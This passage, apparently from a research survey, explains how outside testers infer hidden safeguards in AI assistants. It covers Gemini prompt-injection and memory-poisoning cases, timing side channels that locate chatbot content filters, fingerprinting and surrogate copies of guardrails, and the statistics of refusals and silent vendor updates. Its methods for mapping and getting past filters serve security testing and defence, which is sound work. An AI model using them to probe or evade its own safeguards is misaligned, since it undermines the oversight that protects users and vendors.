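- **Account and product.** Memory was available only to paying subscribers when Rehberger tested it. The team worked with the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant, and tools can differ between them.
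- **Wording and chance.** A model may follow one phrasing and ignore another, or follow the same phrasing only some of the time. Neither side gives a number of attempts.
- **Model.** The assistants could run on different Gemini models, which may call the same tool more or less readily.

A complaint on Google's developer forum shows how much results could depend on the model. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a user describes a task in which the model decides whether to save a note. An older model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, saved it in 8 of 8 runs under every condition. Gemini 3.8 Flash also saved it in 8 of 8 runs when the input was short, but in none of 8 when the message contained a long reflective passage. A researcher who saw only the last result might have concluded that Google had restricted the tool. The complaint is one user's report about the developer interface, and it involves no attack.

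Yair got Gemini to save a memory in his 2025 tests, so a permanent, complete block on memory after untrusted content is very unlikely. A stricter check may still have existed, since he believed his new method met the conditions of such a check. If one was already in place when Rehberger tested, it must not have covered his document.

### How guesses turned into facts

Later accounts often dropped the researchers' caution. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory* says Google's restrictions "seem" to apply in Workspace, but presents the limit on memory as fact. PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a copy of a case from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also treats Rehberger's same-turn rule as an established security control in Gemini. MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, an entry on the general technique,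 however, says only that agents "can include" such controls and does not attribute one to Gemini.

The same happened to Yair's deduction. The Hacker News labelled it as his reading "from black-box testing", while Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* described it as what Google's fix does. These accounts all go back to the tests by Rehberger and by Yair's team, though someone who finds the same rule in three or four places could take them for independent confirmations.

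### Timeline

Publication dates can also mislead. Yair's article appeared more than nine months after he reported the findings and more than six months after Google confirmed the fix, so most people read about a version of Gemini that no longer existed. The table's date for the memory post comes from OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

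| Inferred limit | Observed | Reported to Google | Google's response or change | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Workspace calls in the turn in which untrusted content arrives | November 2023 | November 2023 | Confirmed that it was tracking the issue | February 2024 |
| The same limit on the memory tool | Late 2024 | December 2024 | Rated the risk as low likelihood and low impact; no fix announced by publication | 11 February 2025 |
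| Only the orchestrator can start an agent | By February 2025 | 22 February 2025 | Added or improved confirmations, link checks and classifiers; sent its statement on 26 June 2025 | 2025, with a talk at the Black Hat USA conference |
| A "yes" must fit Gemini's last message | By August 2025 | 17 August 2025 | Confirmed on 14 November 2025 that classifier improvements had mitigated the attacks | 3 June 2026 |

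## Which methods can test for a hidden protection?

The tests on Gemini were most informative when the same action failed in one situation and succeeded in another. A tester can plan such a comparison by keeping the request the same and changing only its source, the tool or the turn. Researchers have also tried to infer hidden protections from response times, from the characteristic errors of known filters, and from the traffic between an app and its server.

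### The controlled comparison

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the example assistant limits what an email can make it do. She adds an unusual appointment to her calendar for Friday, such as "return the blue umbrella", so she will recognise it in an answer. She emails herself from a second account and runs four harmless tests. Each time, she asks for a summary of the email, and one extra sentence contains a request for a lookup.

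| Where the extra sentence is | Public tool | Private tool |
|---|---|---|
| In her own message | "Find flights to Lisbon on Friday" | "List my appointments on Friday" |
| In the email | "Find flights to Lisbon on Friday" | "List my appointments on Friday" |

When the sentence is in her own message, the email contains only small talk, so the assistant has untrusted content in its context in all four tests. If she left out the email whenever she typed the request herself, she would be changing two things at once and couldn't tell which one had changed the result.

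| Lookups that run | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|
| All four | No limit on either tool in this situation |
| All except the calendar lookup that the email asks for | A limit that depends on both the source and the tool, such as the basic rule with an exemption for explicit requests. Training the model to be careful with private data could have the same effect |
| Both flight searches, but neither calendar lookup | A block on sensitive tools while an email is in the context, whoever asks, or a broken calendar tool |
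| Both lookups that she typed, but neither that the email asks for | The assistant does not act on requests in emails, because of training, a classifier or a rule that covers every tool |
| Only the flight search that she typed | A calendar block or fault, in an assistant that also does not act on requests in emails |
| None | Both tools are down, or the assistant may not call another tool after fetching an email |

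Two further tests help explain the third pattern. If she asks for her appointments in a new conversation without an email and gets them, the calendar tool works. She can also ask for them one turn after the summary, when a one-turn block would allow the call but a block for the whole conversation would not.

In practice each lookup will run in some trials and not in others. Let $p$ be the share of trials in which a lookup runs. The part of the email's effect that is specific to the calendar is

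$$D=(p_{\text{user, calendar}}-p_{\text{email, calendar}})-(p_{\text{user, flights}}-p_{\text{email, flights}})$$

Suppose both lookups run in 95% of trials when she types the request. When the email makes the request, the flight search runs in 60% and the calendar lookup in 5%. Then $D=0.90-0.35=0.55$. Vendors have little reason to protect flight search, so its drop of 0.35 probably reflects a general tendency not to act on emails. Any explanation of the remaining 0.55 has to involve the calendar. If the email almost never triggered the flight search either, $D$ would be close to zero even with a strict calendar block, because the assistant would rarely attempt the calendar lookup.

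An outside tester measures visible effects, not tool calls. Researchers who build their own test environment can record the calls too. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), for example, records the name, arguments and result of every call across 1,182 cases. If an outside tester has the appointment "return the blue umbrella" in her calendar and the answer mentions it, she knows that the assistant read the calendar. An answer that omits it doesn't show that the calendar went unread. She should record requests for confirmation separately, since asking before a call is a different rule from blocking it.

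*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a similar design to study whether agents put private information into tool calls after someone has forbidden its use. The information comes from the conversation, a memory, a document or an earlier tool result. A control authorises the use to check that the agent would act on the information if allowed. The calendar lookup that the tester types herself has the same purpose. The main experiment ran only one session per model for most combinations of conditions, so the paper reports counts and does not fit a statistical model to them.

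The comparison is based on a property called noninterference. A system has this property if changing only the untrusted input never changes the outcome that someone wants to protect or, if the system behaves randomly, the probability of that outcome. *PACE* (2026) uses noninterference as a standard without claiming to achieve it, and points out that no audit can list how an agent will behave in every context. Because a tester samples only a few pairs of contexts, she can find a difference but cannot prove that none exists.

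She also has to assume that the assistant doesn't change during the test. *AdaptPrint* (2026), which identifies models from their answers, justifies a similar assumption by noting that a short test usually ends before the vendor updates the model. The assumption is less safe for guardrails, because a vendor can change a policy setting without retraining anything. System prompts also change much more often than fine-tuned models, according to *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). Shuffling the order of the four tests helps, because a change halfway through then affects all of them about equally.

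None of this validates the design for tool restrictions. A sensible first step would be to test it on an assistant whose rule the tester wrote and check whether the results point to the row of the table that matches that rule.

### Response times in 2023

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, used response times to work out where Bard and Bing Chat checked for prohibited content. The idea came from attacks on databases that return no useful output. The attacker tells the database to pause if a guess is correct, then checks whether the response is delayed.

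A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, so a longer answer takes longer. Deng and colleagues first confirmed this by requesting answers of 50 to 200 tokens. They then combined questions in ways that would produce different delays depending on where the check was:

1. For a baseline, they asked two harmless questions together and measured the total time.
2. They put a prohibited question after a harmless one. A check on the user's message should cause a refusal almost at once, while a check on the answer should let the chatbot write its harmless part first.
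3. They put the prohibited question first. A check that runs while the chatbot writes should stop it early, and a check on the finished answer should not save any time.
4. They arranged for a word that a filter would probably reject to appear at a chosen point in the answer. If the filter looks for words, the delay should grow as the word moves further back.

| Mean time in seconds | Bard, 50 tokens | Bard, 200 tokens | Bing Chat, 50 tokens | Bing Chat, 200 tokens |
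|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmless questions | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 20.2 |
| Prohibited question last | 3.7 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 21.6 |
| Prohibited question first | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Filtered word at that position | 3.7 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 22.1 |

Deng and colleagues concluded that both services probably checked the answer, not the user's message, by matching words and analyzing meaning as they wrote the answer.

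The response times support some of this better than the paper's statistics do. For the test with the prohibited question last, the paper averages the $p$-values for all eight combinations of service and length and reports no significant difference from the baseline ($p=0.34$). Averaging $p$-values is not a valid test, and three of the eight combinations do differ significantly. But in all three the chatbot was slower than the baseline, and a check on the user's message should have made it faster. The conclusion still holds, as long as a service stops as soon as it detects a prohibited message. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the test would fail if a service kept writing anyway.

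The evidence for word matching has the same statistical problem. The paper reports an average $p$ of 0.07, yet seven of the eight combinations differ significantly from the baseline. The conclusion is supported instead by the delay, which grows with the position of the word. Because this test varies only the word's position, it gives little reason to believe that the protection also analyzes meaning.

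A model trained to refuse could also cause the large drop in response time when the prohibited question comes first, because it could write one line of apology and stop. This explanation is simpler than the design Deng and colleagues assume, in which a model writes and a separate moderator checks. The team went on to get past both services' protections, which suggests that its assumption was useful but doesn't prove it correct. Neither company confirmed the design that the paper describes.

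### Streaming, caching and server load

Current assistants usually stream their answers, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. *Mirage* (2026) breaks down the total time for an answer of $N$ tokens as

$$T=F+\sum_{i=2}^{N} g_i$$

where $F$ is the time until the first token and $g_i$ is the gap before token $i$. Streaming makes timing easier in one respect, since the tester can see where the text stops and need not infer it from the total. But a vendor may hold text back until a filter has checked it, and the gaps then no longer show how fast the model is writing.

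$F$ is mostly time spent waiting in a queue and processing the prompt, so a busy server lengthens it whether or not a guardrail is present. Caching shortens it, because a server that has recently processed the same opening text can reuse the result. A tester who repeats a prompt might mistake the faster response for an early refusal.

Suppose a model produces a token every 0.02 seconds. A filter that stops a 200-token answer at token 50 ends the response 3 seconds early, which is easy to notice. A check on the user's message and a ten-token refusal by the model differ in response time by only about 0.2 seconds, and time spent in the queue can easily vary by more than that. Even in 2023, answer length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in Bing Chat's response times (the correlation was 0.465). If an assistant calls tools, the response time also includes the time each tool takes.

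More recently, *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used timing under very different conditions to try to infer whether an agent's instructions for using tools told it to ask before consequential actions or to go ahead. The test program ran on the same graphics processor as the agent and timed its own small computations, which slowed down while the agent was working. The agent's model activates only some of its components for each token, and the choice depends on everything in the context, including the approval rule, so the rule affects how long the work takes.

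For unapproved actions, the program identified the setting with 94.17% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all conditions, it was right in 1,093 of 1,200 decisions. On tasks where the agent made the same decision under either rule, it was still right 88.82% of the time, which comparing visible behaviour could not achieve.

An ordinary user of a commercial assistant could not do this, because the program needs access to the same processor, knowledge of the two candidate rules and the exact task, and a chance to measure both rules beforehand. It also tripled the agent's median response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. Fu and colleagues tested only agents they had set up themselves. When they moved the rule from the prompt to a separate program that ran after the model, their timing method no longer identified it, so a restriction enforced in code might not leak this way.

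### Testing for a known guardrail

*Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents AP-Test, a method for checking whether a system contains a particular guardrail that anyone can download. Every trained classifier makes some mistakes that others don't, and AP-Test uses these to identify the guardrail. For each of 50 simple questions, a program looks for a string of text that makes the candidate guardrail flag the question as unsafe while a separate safety scorer still rates it safe. If an assistant refuses these harmless questions when the strings are included, it probably contains the candidate.

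To test for guardrails that check input, the tester sends these questions directly to the assistant. If the guardrails check answers, the tester also asks the assistant to repeat the questions, so that they appear in its output. This second test is less reliable when the assistant doesn't repeat them accurately.

Let $r$ be the share of test questions that the system refuses and $r_t$ the share that the candidate flags when tested alone. The match score is

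$$\left(\frac{\min(r,r_t)}{r_t}\right)^2$$

and a score above 0.5 counts as a match. If the system refuses 45% of the questions and the candidate flags 90%, the score is $(0.45/0.9)^2=0.25$, so the test does not find the candidate. Because of the square, refusing half as often as the candidate earns only a quarter of the full score. The system would have to refuse about 64% of the questions to count as a match.

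The minimum in the formula caps the score at 1, so a system that refuses everything matches any candidate perfectly. The method therefore depends on questions that other guardrails accept. When Yang and colleagues left out the safety scorer while preparing questions for a guardrail called LlamaGuard3, an assistant protected only by a different guardrail, WildGuard, refused 86% of the questions. LlamaGuard3 flagged 98%. The match score would be 0.77, a clear false positive for LlamaGuard3.

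Yang and colleagues tested the full method on assistants whose guardrails they knew. It checked for four candidate guardrails in assistants built on two language models, each with no guardrail or with one of ten. It was 100% accurate on both the input and the output side, and also on 36 assistants that combined different choices for input and output.

A match means that the system contains the candidate guardrail or a close relative of it. Assistants without WildGuard scored at most 0.05 on its input-side questions, but an assistant with LlamaGuard3 scored 0.44, close to the threshold, on the output-side questions for its predecessor, LlamaGuard2. Guardrails that other developers had fine-tuned from the original LlamaGuard scored 0.81 and 1.00 on its input test. Yang and colleagues count these as correct matches because they set out to detect derivatives too.

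A system with a low score may still have some other guardrail. Yang and colleagues did not test proprietary guardrails, rule-based filters, or external moderation services, and they say that identifying a fully proprietary guardrail is harder.

### Training a copy

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without a list of candidate protections. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a surrogate for each of three commercial systems. A surrogate learns to reproduce another system's decisions from recorded inputs and outputs. In the more successful version, the surrogate wrote a response, the commercial system scored it, and training pushed the surrogate towards higher scores. The researchers then generated new examples from the cases where the surrogate and the commercial system differed most.

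The researchers report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 and a cost of less than $85 in fees to the commercial system. They had no access to the vendor's rules and scored rule matching on a multiple-choice test of values that covers nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, so the rate does not show that the surrogate recovered 92% of those rules. A surrogate can choose the same answers as ChatGPT about what is fair or harmful without having learned what ChatGPT's filter blocks. Llama was also trained to follow similar norms, so it might have agreed with ChatGPT on many of the questions before this training. Llama's score from before this training would be needed to measure how much the method contributed.

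Comparing toxicity scores is more informative. Yao and colleagues gave the original systems and the surrogates two sets of test prompts. One contained jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a chatbot produce content its rules forbid, and the other contained prompt injections. The table shows the LlamaGuard scores, where lower means less toxic.

| System | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, surrogate | Injections, original | Injections, surrogate |
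|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT. This result was still better than the best competing method's 0.254, but it is hard to call the copy faithful. The surrogates came much closer to the originals on injections. The choice of judge also matters. With GPT-4o as the judge, the copy of ChatGPT scored 0.470 on injections and the original 0.528, so the copy looked slightly safer. Even identical averages would not show that the two systems block the same prompts.

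The training signal is another reason for doubt, because ChatGPT's score for a piece of text is the rating it gives when asked, and the filter around ChatGPT may block different text. Yao and colleagues describe each system as a model followed by a guardrail, but their data cannot distinguish the effect of a filter from the effect of the model's training.

### From content filters to tool restrictions

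AP-Test and the surrogate study both concern filters that classify text, and neither tested a tool restriction. AP-Test probably would not work on a restriction written in code, because it relies on the odd mistakes of a trained classifier. A rule such as "no calendar calls while an email is in the context" has no such mistakes to find. AP-Test might work if the vendor used a downloadable classifier to approve tool calls, but testers would first need a way to get their own text into the calls that the classifier checks.

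A surrogate model could in principle learn a tool restriction from many records of which tool calls ran in which contexts. But those records would have to come from a test like the two-by-two design. If the restriction is as simple as the basic rule, a tester could infer it directly from the results without training a model.

Several newer methods examine tool calls, but they do so to identify the model behind an agent. *AgentTrace* (2026) uses the arguments of an agent's calls and whether each call succeeds or causes an error. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) tries to identify the model behind an automated attack purely from the attack's effects on the target computer, without choosing the model's input or reading its text. Knowing the model does not reveal the vendor's tool rules. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) similarly argues that evidence for a claim at one level, such as a model family,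 a specific version or a deployed service, does not prove a claim at another.

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* may be more useful here because it presents a method meant to detect whether two conversations came from the same hidden configuration, including the system prompt. If the method worked on commercial assistants, a tester could use it to check whether the vendor had changed something between two rounds of tests, but not whether a tool rule had changed.

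### What the app and its traffic reveal

Sometimes part of a protection runs on the user's device, where a tester can observe it directly. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a new check that Rehberger noticed in the web version of ChatGPT in December 2023. Before displaying an image from an outside address, the browser sent the address to an OpenAI service that checked whether it was safe. If the address failed the check, the browser did not load the image.

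Rehberger could see both the check and its result, which is much stronger evidence than a missing image. He could not see the rule, though, and did not know why one address on his own site passed while another that differed by a single letter failed. He also found that the check could be partly circumvented and that the iPhone app at the time did not have it. Traffic from one app is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same product.

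Willison (2023) found the design a little strange, because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside addresses. His post links to Rehberger's, so it is not an independent observation.

Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT might be looking up addresses in the index of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, though he mentioned other possibilities. More than two years later, OpenAI published its exact-address rule. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger compares his suggestion with that rule. He was right that an index might be involved, but OpenAI uses its own index instead of Bing's.

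People can rarely check an outsider's guess against the vendor's own description. This guess matched it fairly well, but the check is imperfect. According to Rehberger, OpenAI added further protections around August 2025, so the published rule may not be the one he saw in 2023. An index of exact addresses would explain why two nearly identical addresses received different verdicts, but so would other rules.

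Microsoft's solution to the same problem was easier to inspect. In May 2023 it restricted images in Bing Chat with a Content-Security-Policy header, a line a website sends to the browser to specify where the page may load content from. The browser has to read this line to enforce it, so a tester can read it too.

Tool restrictions are usually harder to observe than either of these. The orchestrator normally runs on the vendor's servers, and the browser may receive only the finished answer, so the traffic will probably not show whether the vendor's code blocked a call or the model never proposed it. Some apps do show which tool the assistant is using, and a failed call may leave an error message in the traffic. A message that names a policy would be good evidence of a restriction, but the lack of one would be very weak evidence that no restriction exists.

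### Asking the assistant

A tester can also ask the assistant what it is not allowed to do, but the usefulness of the answer depends on where the rule is. Fu and colleagues point out that if the model decides whether to request approval, the rule has to be in its context. The model may then be able to repeat the rule, but it may also misstate it or follow an instruction to keep it secret. If separate software applies the rule, the model does not need to receive it and may be unable to report it.

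Models do not reliably detect that they lack this information. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on 60 tasks that broke a company policy and 60 similar ones that did not, while hiding the facts that determined which were which. Depending on the model, the agents carried out 54 to 59 of the forbidden tasks and made errors on 2 to 8 of the permitted ones. The tests covered workplace policies, not guardrails in a commercial assistant, but a model asked about a rule in its vendor's code lacks the relevant facts in much the same way, so its answer can only be a guess, perhaps based on how such products usually work.

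In 2023, Deng and colleagues found large differences in how chatbots explained their refusals. When ChatGPT refused a request, it named the policy the request violated and gave more detail when asked. Bing Chat and Bard gave general refusals. When the researchers asked these two which policy was involved, neither answered, and both responded as if the original request had never been made.

Even ChatGPT's explanations were not a reliable guide to what it would refuse. OpenAI's usage policy at the time prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, yet ChatGPT answered Deng and colleagues' test questions on that subject. A chatbot that recited the policy would have described a limit they did not find in practice.

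An assistant's explanation is better evidence if it reflects something the assistant received during the task. For example, the orchestrator might send the model an error message that the calendar is unavailable after an email, and the model might pass this on. The user usually cannot tell such a report from an invented one. Asking again in new conversations does not resolve this, because the same model can make the same wrong guess each time. If the assistant claims that it cannot open the calendar after reading an email, the tester can check by asking for her Friday appointments with and without an email in the conversation and seeing whether the umbrella appears.

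## What can outside tests not establish?

Suppose the tester emails herself the sentence "List my appointments on Friday", asks the assistant to summarise the email, and sees no mention of the umbrella appointment. The calendar lookup apparently didn't run. At least five things could explain this, and she needs further tests to tell them apart because the assistant's own explanation is poor evidence.

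### Five explanations for one refusal

The table gives a result that would point to each explanation, and a question that would stay open whatever she tried.

| Explanation | Result that would point to it | Question that outside tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Code blocks the call | The lookup fails however she words the email, and works again as soon as some condition ends, such as the turn | Does the code apply a fixed rule, or consult a model that always refuses? |
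| Training has made the model reluctant | The lookup runs with some wordings and not with others, and the pattern changes when she picks another model in the same app | Would a reluctance that never failed in her tests ever fail? |
| A classifier removed the request | The assistant cannot quote that sentence when she asks what the email said, though it quotes the rest | Did a classifier remove the sentence, or did the vendor train the model not to repeat it? |
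| The assistant lacks permission | The lookup also fails when she types the request herself, in a conversation without an email | Did the vendor withhold access for security, or for another reason, such as an unfinished launch in her country? |
| The planner judged the calendar irrelevant | The lookup runs when her own question makes the calendar useful, as in "Does anything in this email clash with my Friday?" | Did the planner now see a use for the calendar, or does a rule exempt requests that the user makes herself? |

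Results from outside tests can suggest what causes refusals, but they don't prove it. For example, if a vendor paired each model with its own set of rules, switching models would change the pattern of refusals even if code caused every one.

The open questions share a cause. Let $P_A(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a system with design $A$ responds to input $x$ with output $y$, and let $P_B$ be the same for design $B$. If

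$$P_A(y\mid x)=P_B(y\mid x)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y$$

then no outside test can tell the two designs apart, however many trials she runs. A line of code that bars the calendar after an email and a classifier that rejects every such call would satisfy this condition. Most pairs of designs differ somewhere, but the tester has to find an input where they do.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test of whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises. The test can detect that the responses differ from the genuine ones, but it cannot determine whether the cause is a different model, an added tool or some other change in the surrounding software.

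Vendors also combine protections, and one can hide another. If code blocks every calendar call after the assistant reads an email, the tester sees the same refusals whether or not the vendor has trained the model to be cautious. Evidence of a block is therefore not evidence that other protections are absent.

The wording of a refusal sometimes helps show whether the model or a separate component produced it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle political topics, distinguishes "canned" refusals, in which a fixed message seems to replace the model's answer, from "generated" ones, which the model writes and which may vary between attempts. The study can only estimate which refusals are canned. The same message in every trial would suggest a separate component, but a model can also learn to repeat a stock sentence.

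### What 20 refusals show

Suppose the tester repeats the test 20 times and the lookup never runs. Let $r$ be the probability that it runs in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no calls in $n$ trials is $(1-r)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $r$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 trials the bound is 13.9%, so her results are compatible with an email that triggers the lookup about one time in seven. To lower the bound to 1%, she would need about 300 trials in which the lookup never ran.

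Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at $3/n$. It also addresses how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and testers should ask the same question about their own trials. If the assistant mentions the umbrella in only 80% of the trials in which it reads the calendar, the bound for 20 trials rises from 13.9% to 17.4%.

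The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If only 30 of 300 trials ran on a phone, the bound for phones is about 10%, not 1%.

Some trials may not test the limit, because the assistant may not attempt the calendar call. If it acts on requests in emails only 60% of the time, it attempted the call in perhaps 12 of the 20 trials. If none of those 12 attempts succeeded, the upper bound on how often an attempt succeeds is 22%. The tester can estimate the number of attempts by putting a request for a flight search in the same email, although the model may be more likely to search for flights than to open a calendar.

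### A block or a strong reluctance?

A strict block in code would stop the lookup every time. A trained tendency to refuse that fails 5% of the time would produce 20 refusals in a row with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The 20 refusals are therefore only 2.8 times as likely with the block as with the trained tendency. Favouring the block by about 100 to 1 would take 90 refusals in a row.

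| Refusals in a row | 95% upper bound on the call rate | Odds for a block over a reluctance that fails 5% of the time | Odds for a block over a reluctance that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 2.8 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 90 | 3.3% | 101 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.8 million to 1 | 20 to 1 |

These odds reflect only the evidence from the trials. If the tester had initially thought the reluctance was four times as likely as a block, the reluctance would still be slightly more likely after 20 refusals.

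The odds also depend heavily on the assumed failure rate. A tester who considers every rate between 0 and 100% equally likely would calculate odds of 21 to 1 for a block from the same 20 refusals, because she would be comparing the block mostly with models that fail often. That is a poor assumption for current models. As vendors train their models better, outsiders find it harder to tell whether refusals come from training or from code. If a trained reluctance failed 0.08% of the time, the upper limit Anthropic gives for attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in one internal test, a tester would need about 5,750 refusals to reach odds of 100 to 1 for a block.

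A single success is far more informative than a single refusal. If the lookup runs even once when the only request for it was in the email, the assistant has no protection that blocks every such lookup, at least for that account on that day.

### Trials that share wording or an account

All these calculations assume independent trials. But a model often reacts to the same wording in the same way, so repeating one email 20 times may amount to little more than one trial. If repeats always gave the same result, 20 trials with one wording would give an upper bound of 95%, and four trials with each of five wordings would give an upper bound of 45%.

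*RefusalBench* (2026) shows how closely repeated trials of the same prompt can agree. It gave 141 prompts about biological research to three versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but version 4.7 newly refused 23 of the prompts, changing the result in 112 of their 115 trials. Those 112 changes are therefore evidence about 23 prompts rather than 112 separate findings.

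Repeated prompts carry some information. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) found enough cases where a model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one to estimate how refusals affect users. But Kireyev grouped the data by user when calculating the uncertainty, which allows for similarities between one person's conversations.

For a fixed number of trials, trying more wordings is usually better than repeating the same ones. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected changes in a model better with ten answers to each of five prompts than with 50 answers to one prompt.

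A tester who runs every trial from one account can't tell whether other users would get the same refusals, however many times she repeats the test or changes the wording. Her trials all share the same subscription, settings, region and conversation history, and any of these could be causing the refusals.

### An attacker does not pick wordings at random

Even independent trials measure only an average over the wordings the tester chose, and an attacker needs just one that works. Suppose one wording in a thousand always gets through and the rest never do. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 74% chance of seeing only refusals, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it every time.

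In the DeepMind tests of Gemini, one attack program's success rate against Spotlighting more than quadrupled once it adapted its injections to that defence. A 1% bound from harmless emails therefore does not estimate an attacker's chances of success. The bound would be more reassuring if the tester knew that a block in code caused the refusals, because rewording an injection cannot bypass a rule that does not depend on wording.

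### When the system changes

A vendor can change the assistant between two trials without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides such changes into three layers. The vendor may change the model itself, the system around it (such as its instructions, classifiers, routing and access to tools), or the surface, as when the chatbot behaves differently from the API that developers' programs use. A new tool restriction would fall in the system layer and could leave the model unchanged.

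*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early study of this problem. It reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in its March 2023 version to 51% in its June version, partly because the later version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. Because these were publicly identified as different versions, the result shows how much an update can change a model's behavior, but it does not show that OpenAI made an update secretly.

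*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct example. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Model names offer limited protection against this. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version a general name such as "gpt-5" refers to. From May 2024, DeepSeek replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. A consumer app may show no version, and even a fixed model name would not identify the tool rules around the model.

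Vendors often release a new version to a small share of accounts first. If a rule is active on 10% of accounts, a tester with one account has a 90% chance of missing it, however many trials she runs. With ten accounts she still has a 35% chance of missing it, and she would need 29 to bring that below 5%. This assumes the vendor picks accounts at random. If it starts with one country or with business customers, she could test 29 personal accounts in another country and never encounter the rule.

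Differences between users can also persist after a launch, so two testers who disagree about a restriction may both be right. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that identical prompts can produce different responses in a plain API call and in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the chatbots personalise their answers. Protections can differ by device too. In 2023, Rehberger found that ChatGPT's web version checked image addresses but its iPhone app did not.

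Some differences are accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, a tester who makes ten requests has a 17% chance of missing it.

### Detecting a change from outside

Researchers have developed several ways to notice such changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples. The tester collects answers to the same prompts at two different times and checks whether answers from the same period resemble each other more than answers from different periods. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two earlier answers to a prompt, $z$ and $z'$ two later ones, and $k$ the number of positions at which two answers have the same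 token. The measure of change, averaged over the prompts, is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

If nothing has changed, the true value is zero. To check whether an observed value could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the earlier and later answers together many times and recalculates the value each time.

With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models against the weights Meta had published, and 11 differed. A service that passes may still have changed in ways the chosen prompts do not reveal. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof that a service is genuine.

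Newer methods are cheap enough to run continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its first token, which shift slightly after even minor changes to the model. They found 37 suspected changes and asked four providers about some of the earlier ones, but none confirmed any. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

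Only about a quarter of the services they could reach revealed those probabilities. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model makes one of them the clear favorite. Over 23 days, it flagged lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. The provider's public log confirmed one of them, in which one Mistral model replaced another.

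These methods do little to reveal changes in tool restrictions. If a vendor adds a rule to the orchestrator, the model's response to "x" can stay the same, so a month without an alarm is no evidence that the tool rules stayed the same. An alarm also doesn't prove that the model changed, because minor changes to the settings sometimes triggered one in tests by Miao and colleagues when the model had not changed.

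It makes more sense to repeat the tool tests themselves, as *RefusalBench* did with its prompts. The tester can run the same four lookups, including the two she types herself, with the same wordings on several dates. If the calendar lookup from the email starts running while the other three results stay the same, the vendor has probably changed something specific to that case. She should compare the shift with normal variation before concluding this. Chen and colleagues found that a single version disagreed with itself on 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

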